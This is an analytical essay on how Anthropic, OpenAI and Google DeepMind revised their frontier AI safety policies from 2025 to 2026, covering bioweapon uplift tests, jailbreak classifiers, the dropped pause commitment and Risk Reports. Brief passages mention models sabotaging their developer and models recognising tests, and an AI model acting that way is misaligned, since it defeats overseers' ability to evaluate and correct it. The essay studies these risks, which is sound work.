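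The critical blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts part of this. It considers it fair to leave the exact safeguards open, since they are hard to specify in advance, but argues that the new version failed the "LeCun test", which is whether a policy would still be good enough if a developer with other views adopted it. The test is named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic risk. A sceptic can satisfy a requirement to make a convincing case by being easily convinced, whereas an outsider can check whether a model passed a fixed test, even if the test is crude. The decision procedure amounted to little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding, and the post calls for strong outside auditing.

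### Versions 2.1 and 2.2: later levels and insiders

In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a second weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. It also split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The upper level was a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which the company defined as two years of normal progress in one. It estimated that training compute had grown 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024, with better algorithms contributing a further factor of 2.8 and improvements after training roughly 3. Together, these multiply to about 35 times a year. Two years' worth is 35 squared, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

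The same revision dropped Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define ASL-4, including its warning tests, by the time it reached ASL-3. The company now committed only to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, on the grounds that capabilities do not naturally arrive in neat levels. The journalist Garrison Lovely drew attention to the change in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), published on the day Opus 4 came out. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later pointed out that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had covered the warning tests as well. The policy also left the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update, so Anthropic was about to operate at ASL-3 without having published them.

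Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed only which people ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all insiders compromised by a state, and any insider who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. It still promised controls against employees without such access.

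Anthropic argued that neither of the dangers behind ASL-3 depended much on theft by staff. The weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They would more likely use a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's protections, than stolen weights. In the AI research case, the concern was a model sabotaging the company from inside.

Critics disputed both points. Thieves might steal the weights for commercial reasons, and the model could then spread widely. A model that can replace a junior researcher would also be very useful to a less careful developer. Hackers often break in through an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own staff from stealing the weights may not be able to stop organised criminals, and the standard still required protection against them. Anthropic had not disclosed how many people had this kind of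 access.

The timing drew the most suspicion. In the discussion under Lovely's article, one critic wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its security requirements" about a week earlier. If Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet it, the company may have been out of compliance while it held Opus 4's weights under the old standard. The dates do not prove this, since Anthropic could have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, because the company judged its own compliance and the yearly outside review it had promised would cover only procedure.

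### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic had expected this decision. It had judged that its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the weapons threshold, but had noticed improvement on bioweapons-related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to need practice running them.

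The evidence came from a mixture of tests. In the system card released with Claude 4, Anthropic distinguished tests that can rule out a capability from tests that can establish one. The second kind sets a higher bar and costs much more, because it usually involves trials with people.

In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 42%. Anthropic divided each AI group's score by the internet group's and called the result uplift. It judged that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5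 times or more would add significant risk.

| Test | Result that would help rule the threshold out | Result that would indicate danger | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Below the experts' average of 22.1% | None given | Above | Above |
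| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches experts on fewer than 27 of 33 | None given | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4's result in the planning trial was under the 2.8 line, which read literally ruled the threshold out, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the line to do so. This seems right for such a small trial, since Opus 4 would have been exactly on the line if the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 passed the danger mark on one virology task, but did slightly worse than older Claude models on the knowledge questions. The questions with images no longer distinguished between models, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts. Every participant in the planning trial also made at least one critical error.

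Anthropic therefore relied on judgement, as intended under version 2.0. This led it to treat Opus 4 more strictly than a fixed limit of 2.8 would have required. It could also clear Sonnet 4, which had scored in the uncertain middle range on both virology tasks, because of the model's lower uplift and Deloitte's finding that it performed much like its predecessor.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) of the research group Epoch AI examined eight developers' biological tests. They found no strong evidence that the models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, mainly because the tests provided little evidence either way. They considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified for the same reason. They also questioned the fivefold danger threshold. Five times 25% is 125%, which no group could score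 if the scale stopped at 100%, and Anthropic had published neither the scale's range nor the marking scheme.

The new safeguards targeted universal jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and used them to train separate models called Constitutional Classifiers. These check Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful answers, at first only those about biological weapons. Vetted organisations can obtain exemptions. The company also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and aimed to strengthen the classifiers against each new one within days or weeks.

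Anthropic described more than a hundred security controls to protect the weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access. It also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a model's weights are a very large file, a low enough limit would force a thief to spend a long time copying them, giving the company a good chance of noticing.

Anthropic called all this provisional and said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests cleared the model. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that "we're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". The safeguards lasted, and in the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to maintaining or improving them for models that can significantly help people with basic training make catastrophic chemical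 or biological weapons.

### OpenAI's High level in biology and hacking

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and reduced its four risk levels to two. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, while one at the Critical level could create new ones. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process without human involvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

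In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and treated it as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. Both times OpenAI said it was applying the safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no equivalent threshold for hacking. It listed cyber operations as a capability to keep under assessment, because Anthropic was unsure which safeguards would be appropriate and whether the same skills might help defenders as much as attackers. If Anthropic and OpenAI had built models with the same hacking ability, only OpenAI's policy would have required a response.

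### A laboratory trial and its limits

Written tests cannot show whether a novice could do the physical work, and the few earlier hands-on studies were mostly short or had ten or fewer participants. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest public trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with or without language models. The participants worked independently on five tasks modelled on reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group, and independent adjudicators judged the outcomes.

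In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without it, so the difference could easily be chance. With so few people succeeding, a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. By a standard power calculation, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI had raised the rate from 6.6% to about 22%.

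Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the individual tasks, which gave them more successes to work with. They estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. The estimate also carries less weight than a planned one would, because they chose the analysis after seeing the data.

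Even a precise figure for one task would leave the overall risk unclear. Suppose a weapon requires three such tasks in a row, and AI multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4. If the tasks are independent and success is rare to begin with, the chance of completing all three is multiplied by 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7, which is almost at the line Anthropic used for Opus 4. The same calculation with the ends of the interval gives anything from 0.4 to 18, so a modest uncertainty about each step becomes a huge one about the outcome.

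The trial counts against the most alarming view of these models, since about 95% of novices with AI help failed to complete the sequence. Under these conditions, mid-2025 models did not turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist, but the trial cannot settle whether they had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky's illustrative figure for a threshold was a 10% chance of success for a novice with six months to spend, and with only four successes, the true rate in the AI group could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Real attackers might also be more persistent than volunteers. But Ho and Berg had warned before the results came out that such trials can overstate the danger by supplying equipment an attacker would have to find, or by setting tasks that are too simple.

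Laboratory trials are also too slow to inform a decision about whether to release a model next month. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the results of an extensive trial it had supported were still ambiguous, and that such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

### What "cannot rule out" does to a tripwire

A company that acts when it "cannot rule out" a capability applies safeguards once it can no longer show through testing that the model is safe, which may happen long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic anticipated "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

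This is mostly an advantage for safety. A company that waited for proof might get it from an actual attack, whereas Anthropic's approach gave it working safeguards while the question was still open. But when a company acts then depends heavily on how hard its tests are, because harder tests let it wait longer and still be confident.

It also depends on how easily the company is satisfied. Ho and Berg noted that OpenAI's o4-mini, released a month before Opus 4, was broadly as capable as Opus 4, but outsiders could not tell how it would have scored in Anthropic's planning trial. They found that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they ran biological tests. A developer that does not look for a capability will find no reason to act, unless its policy requires it to show that the capability is absent.

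Precaution also makes it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence it could take to governments and rivals. Instead, it was in what it called a "zone of ambiguity", where easy tests could no longer provide a strong argument that the risk was low, and no test could provide one that it was high. This uncertainty justified protecting its own models but was a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same.

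These activations did not test any company's willingness to pause either, because each developer had safeguards it considered adequate and released its model with them. Anthropic described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. Running a classifier as a precaution is easier to accept than stopping work for a year. If the safeguards for a later threshold did not exist, the same rule would require a company to stop because of a danger it could not demonstrate, while a rival with the same evidence might continue.

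### What the policies already said about rivals

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its requirements if a rival was about to cross a threshold recklessly. OpenAI had added a similar provision a month earlier, in the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can adjust its requirements only if it rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's.

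Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision, and its conditions are weaker than they may appear. If a rival's safeguards stopped 50% of misuse attempts and OpenAI's stopped 99%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. By the marginal-risk argument, whether this would meaningfully increase the overall risk depends on how many attackers would have used the rival's model anyway, which OpenAI would estimate for itself. In the provision's favour, OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released a model, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was on track to cross a threshold. However, Anthropic also promised to press the US government for regulation, which OpenAI's conditions do not include.

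Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework (revised again that September), stating that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless every developer with comparable models adopts them. Security is the clearest case, since protecting one company's weights achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another. Google DeepMind therefore presented these measures as recommendations to the industry collectively, and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic took a similar position on its own strictest requirements a year after the February version.

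## February 2026: Anthropic drops the unilateral pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with a complete rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version still names dangerous capabilities in advance, but it drops the company's commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, along with the instructions for pausing training and withdrawing a model. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter unilaterally. It attributes the change to a collective action problem.

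Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described the earlier commitments as "implied", but others think they were stronger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The text of version 2.2 supports the stronger reading on training, since Anthropic committed to pausing training until it had met the ASL-3 security standard. But it had activated ASL-3 in May 2025, so by 2026 this pause was unlikely to happen. For later thresholds it had only the general commitment and a promise to define the safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them. The rewrite therefore mostly changed what Anthropic would do about models it had not yet built. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi still regarded it as breaking promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

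### What else changed, and the revisions to July

Under version 2.2, if a model reached the lower of the two AI research thresholds, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing their own goals to acceptable levels. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, it dropped the lower threshold and kept a version of the upper one.

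Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with hacking, which version 2.2 had listed only for further study. The policy gives no reason. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to be catastrophic. Version 3.4 still had no threshold for hacking in July, a month before OpenAI's announcement about Astra. Version 3.0 also omits version 2.2's commitments to rehearse for a pause in training and to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection.

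Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July, and version 3.4 appears to be the latest:

- **Version 3.1, 2 April.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) reworded the automated R&D threshold, which a model can now also cross by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also clarified that it may pause when its commitments do not require it to, and changed how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. Version 3.0 had promised feedback from "separate internal reviewers", but by version 3.4 the word "separate" had gone.
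- **Version 3.2, 29 April.** The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers.
- **Version 3.3, 26 May.** Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and adjusted the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.
- **Version 3.4, 8 July.** It revised the automated R&D threshold again and changed several rules for Risk Reports, including who inside the company sees the unredacted text.

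### The three columns

The centre of the new policy is a table. The left column lists capability thresholds, the middle column summarises Anthropic's own plans, and the right column sets out what Anthropic recommends for every frontier developer. In version 3.4 it comes down to this:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
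| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND SL4 security |
| Being in a position to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' capabilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not do this |
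| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Pursue security research, log all critical AI development, test the models' behaviour and publish Risk Reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves, probably with RAND SL4 security |

The right column mostly calls for an argument instead of a fixed set of controls. Anthropic considers lists of controls for future models too rigid, and now uses ASLs only to describe protections it already has. It recognises that one developer may accept an argument that another would reject, a problem critics had raised about version 2.0. Anthropic would prefer that third parties, probably under national regulation, decide which arguments are good enough, but until they do, each developer judges its own.

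The middle column is less firm than it looks. A footnote describes it as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, so it adds nothing to them. In the first row, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now. In the last row, several entries are goals that Anthropic explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. thezvi called the whole policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", which is fair for the last row but too strong for the first.

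### Novel weapons and RAND SL4

The row on novel weapons replaced a threshold in version 2.2 about helping moderately resourced state programmes. In version 3.0, a model crossed the new threshold if it could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. Since version 3.3, the model must be able to substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if it lets that team do work, from design to release, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon now only has to be comparable to Covid-19 or worse, but significant help is no longer enough, so it is unclear whether models will reach the threshold sooner or later than before.

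Once a model crosses it, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, covering the most likely routes to such a weapon. It will also identify the most worrying routes and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. Its more demanding recommendation for the whole industry is that even well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with RAND SL4, the fourth of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights, which is meant to resist most operations by well-resourced state attackers.

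Williams and Freund equate SL4 with what Anthropic used to call the ASL-4 security standard. In version 2.2, Anthropic required ASL-4 security "at minimum" for the upper AI research threshold. It only expected the weapons threshold to require ASL-4, and had not yet worked out what that would involve. The clearest move from requirement to recommendation was therefore in the AI research row, while for weapons an expectation became a recommendation. Anthropic does not now promise to meet SL4 unilaterally in either row.

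This could leave a gap. The ASL-3 security standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, because the company expected tests to confirm that a model at that level would not help them much. By definition, a model past the novel weapons threshold would help well-resourced teams, some of which could be state programmes. Anthropic may well protect such a model better than ASL-3 requires, but its stated minimum does not cover some of the attackers with the most to gain from stealing it.

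### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Their substance did not change between versions 3.0 and 3.4.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises | Is delay required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | It has, or will imminently have, a model past the automated R&D threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes its lead is significant |
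| Rivals have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does |
| A rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

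Only the automated R&D threshold can trigger a required delay. If a model crosses only the novel weapons threshold, these commitments don't require Anthropic to wait, even if the company is years ahead of everyone else.

The evidence rules also make a delay easier to end than to start. Under the first commitment, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead, but it can resume once it stops believing that its lead is significant. The second commitment applies only if every relevant competitor can make a strong safety argument. If four rivals can and a fifth cannot, Anthropic does not have to match the four, although it should still try to adopt any of their individual safeguards that meet the third test.

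### Close rivals with weak safeguards

Suppose Anthropic has a model past the automated R&D threshold, its security is not ready, and a rival with weak safeguards is two months behind. A promise to pause regardless of what competitors do has the greatest drawbacks in this situation.

Under version 3.4, the first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because at least one rival cannot make a strong safety argument. The third might require Anthropic to copy a particular measure, but not to wait. Anthropic would therefore have no duty to delay, though it would still have to follow its own plans and publish its risk assessment. It could also choose to pause, and it writes in version 3.4 that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, even in cases its commitments do not cover. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general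 release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The old policy would have required a pause in this case, but it had an escape clause written for almost exactly this situation. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in pressing for regulation. Under version 3.4, it must still acknowledge the risk. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation, but the policy sets no minimum effort. The practical change in this case is therefore smaller than the loss of the pause commitment suggests, though it is much larger when compared with the 2023 policy, which allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency.

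The two versions differ more in other cases. The table assumes that Anthropic does not yet have the safeguards it considers necessary.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D threshold, clear lead | Pause | Delay |
| Automated R&D threshold, rivals close and all careful | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| Automated R&D threshold, rivals close and at least one careless | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the escape clause | No delay required |
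| Automated R&D threshold, too little known about rivals | Pause | No delay required, though Anthropic must use its judgement |
| Novel weapons threshold only | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the escape clause | No delay required, whatever rivals do |

The entries for version 2.2 are based on its general commitment, because Anthropic had written detailed pause instructions only for ASL-3. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.4 also leaves it unclear whether Anthropic would pause, even if it failed to meet the safeguards it still promises unilaterally.

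### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic added two kinds of document in version 3.0 to put pressure on itself and inform outsiders. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals, though it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious just because it cannot reach them. Staff, the board and the Trust see the Roadmap, and the public gets a redacted version.

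One of the easier first goals was to launch unconventional research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched them, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Launching a research project does not make model weights harder to steal, so the later goals will be a better measure of progress.

A second goal had a clearer test. Anthropic wanted its internal red team to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a deadline of 1 January 2027, expressed moderate confidence in meeting it, and finished on 6 October 2026. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.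 The comparison used a stated standard, although Anthropic designed and judged it. The goal also shows how the Roadmap can partly serve as a deadline without a threat to stop training.

### Risk Reports

The second new document, the Risk Report, covers every publicly deployed model. It must also cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from automated R&D or sabotage, including any model that does large-scale research entirely on its own. For each kind of threat, Anthropic estimates the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It also says whether it believes its models have crossed a threshold and whether it meets its own recommendations to the industry. Finally, it explains whether the benefits justify the overall risk. Readers can therefore see where Anthropic falls short of its recommendations, unless redactions remove too much of the reasoning.

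Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, for example, presents the case on misaligned models as eight numbered claims, among them that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It also describes the limitations of the case, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

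Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and does not have to publish one before releasing a model. Since July, a report may describe the company's position as of up to 30 days before publication. A model that Anthropic begins using internally just after one report's cut-off might therefore not be covered by a report for about seven months. To limit such gaps, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

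### Outside review and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic must commission an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Neither condition alone triggers a review under this rule. In the middle column's summary, Anthropic commits to external review at the automated R&D threshold without mentioning redactions, but that column is only an overview, so the narrower rule presumably governs. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required a review, but that it was already running pilots.

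Reviewers must know how tests can mislead, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and must not depend entirely on companies like it for their income. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, though since July Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They can publish criticism but cannot block a release, and the board may finish with the report before the reviewers do.

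The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, has gained influence over outside review since February. It can now request a review of any Risk Report, public or private, and must approve the choice of reviewers. It can also declare on its own judgement that a report is significantly redacted, as can the board, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

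Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Trust. When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This makes it harder for two executives to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. However, the policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major part. The Responsible Scaling Officer settles questions of interpretation, and is also one of the two executives who could approve the report without the board and the Trust if marginal risk did not play a major part.

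### What stayed in place

Anthropic weakened its commitment to stronger protections for future models, but Williams and Freund emphasise that it did not lower any existing safeguards. The old policy set a demanding standard that Anthropic could lower if other developers were careless. The new policy sets a lower standard and commits Anthropic to exceeding it only if it has a clear lead or other developers do the same.

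Anthropic still lets staff report possible violations anonymously, promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees raising safety concerns, and has its procedures reviewed by outsiders every year. But it has narrowed access to the unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance in version 3.0 to a guaranteed minimum of 200 employees in version 3.4. The rest get a lightly redacted copy.

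Anthropic may now publish a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect instead of beforehand. The board still only has to consult the Trust about changes, so it could remove the powers the Trust gained in 2026 even if the Trust objected.

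## Does pausing alone reduce risk? The argument and the replies

Anthropic defended the February 2026 change with an argument about what happens when one developer stops and the others do not. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the key passage of the policy. As premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do.
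2. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that pauses loses its ability to do safety research and to influence how AI develops.

Conclusion: a lone pause could make the world less safe, so a developer should not promise one in advance.

Anthropic writes only that a lone pause "could" have this result. The argument therefore supports dropping the promise but does not show that Anthropic should never pause alone.

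Few people dispute premise 1. Premise 2 is ambiguous, because "set the pace" could mean that careless developers take the lead or that they speed up. If rivals continue at the same speed, the pause removes the developer's own contribution to the risk and adds no new risk. A lone pause raises the risk only if some of the abandoned work moves to rivals, or if the risk depends heavily on who is ahead afterwards.

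Whether Premise 3 holds depends on the length of the pause. A developer that stops training for three months still has its staff and can study its latest model. After three years, its model would be far behind, and it might be unable to study the dangers that matter most, since some may appear only in very advanced systems.

Doubts about partial pauses predate version 3. The 2023 post *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that a global, long-lasting and well-enforced pause, including limits on some computing hardware, could reduce risk significantly. It says the effects would be "more ambiguous" if only the West stopped large training runs and chip production continued. One reason may be that chips would accumulate during the pause, letting developers train much larger models as soon as it ended.

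### Karnofsky's further reasons

Karnofsky (2026) gave a longer defence, in a personal capacity, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the day Anthropic released version 3.0. He does not think the race is mainly a coordination problem like the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down, but each does better by racing. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, offering to stop if they stop would not work on them, and only regulation would.

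His other reasons concern the old policy's effects inside Anthropic. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds expected to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

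Anthropic supports this point with RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest of its five security levels, is "currently not possible". But version 3 recommends roughly SL4 for its most demanding thresholds, so the quotation does not show that the recommended level is impossible. Karnofsky's claim has better support from one of his critics, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka had been telling Anthropic employees for years that no company could resist state hackers without drastic measures, and that Anthropic would change its security requirements before it had to meet them.

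Karnofsky also thought the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, which would have hurt it badly and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable call. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

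The distortion is a problem, but dropping the pause is only one way to remove it. Anthropic could instead have let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky explains that the company was reluctant to rely on outside reviewers yet because they would see highly sensitive information, and Anthropic would have little recourse if they criticised it unfairly. Many of the non-profits that could do the work might also hope for donations from Anthropic's staff. These are good reasons to build up outside review gradually, but they don't show that a company that cannot judge itself fairly when a pause is at stake should drop the pause and keep judging itself.

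He also argues that a company that sets its goals by asking what would make the risk low may end up with goals nobody can reach, leaving staff to either gamble on long shots or do ordinary work and hope. He compares this to running, where chasing a personal record leads to a better time than chasing the world record. ASL-3 security was a mixed case. It led Anthropic to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which he considers a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected duller security work that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

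Finally, regulation did not follow as he had hoped. His main goals for these policies were to make companies work harder on safeguards, build agreement about the risks and give lawmakers something to copy; a large voluntary pause was never one of them. When Anthropic issued the first policy in 2023, prospects for strict regulation were near their peak. Since then, several jurisdictions have required companies to have such policies, but in his view none has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. The EU's code, with its test of acceptable risk, is a partial exception.

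He has found that lawmakers are much more willing to require what companies already do. This is awkward for the new policy too, since a recommendation that no company follows is hard to turn into law. He keeps the recommendations in case the political climate changes.

### A break-even calculation

Whether a unilateral pause lowers risk depends partly on how much of the paused work moves elsewhere. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

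Suppose a developer's work over the next six months carries a risk *a* of causing a catastrophe. If its less careful rival did the same work, the risk would be *b*. When the developer pauses, a share *d* of the work moves to the rival, because customers switch, investors redirect their money or staff change jobs. The world avoids *a* but takes on *d* × *b*. During the pause, the risk therefore falls only if

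*a* > *d* × *b*

With *a* at 2% and *b* at 5%, the break-even share is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. If 10% of the work moves, the pause removes 2 percentage points of risk and adds 0.5, so total risk falls by 1.5 points. If 60% moves, the pause removes 2 points and adds 3, so total risk rises by 1 point.

How much competitors offset a pause probably depends on what the developer pauses. If it withdraws a model from sale, customers can switch to a competitor the same day. If it stops training its next model but keeps selling the current one, customers have little reason to leave at first. Competitors already training as fast as their chips and money allow also cannot immediately speed up. The argument against pausing alone is therefore stronger for long halts to sales than for short halts to training.

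A lead helps because the rival's models are less dangerous while it catches up. Suppose each six months of displaced work carries a 1% risk until the rival reaches the level where the developer stopped, and a 5% risk after that. The developer's own risk stays at 2% per six months of work.

| Developer's lead | Length of pause | Average risk of the displaced work | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
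| None | 6 months | 5% | 40% |
| 3 months | 12 months | 4% | 50% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3% | 67% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1% | None: the pause lowers risk even if all the work moves |

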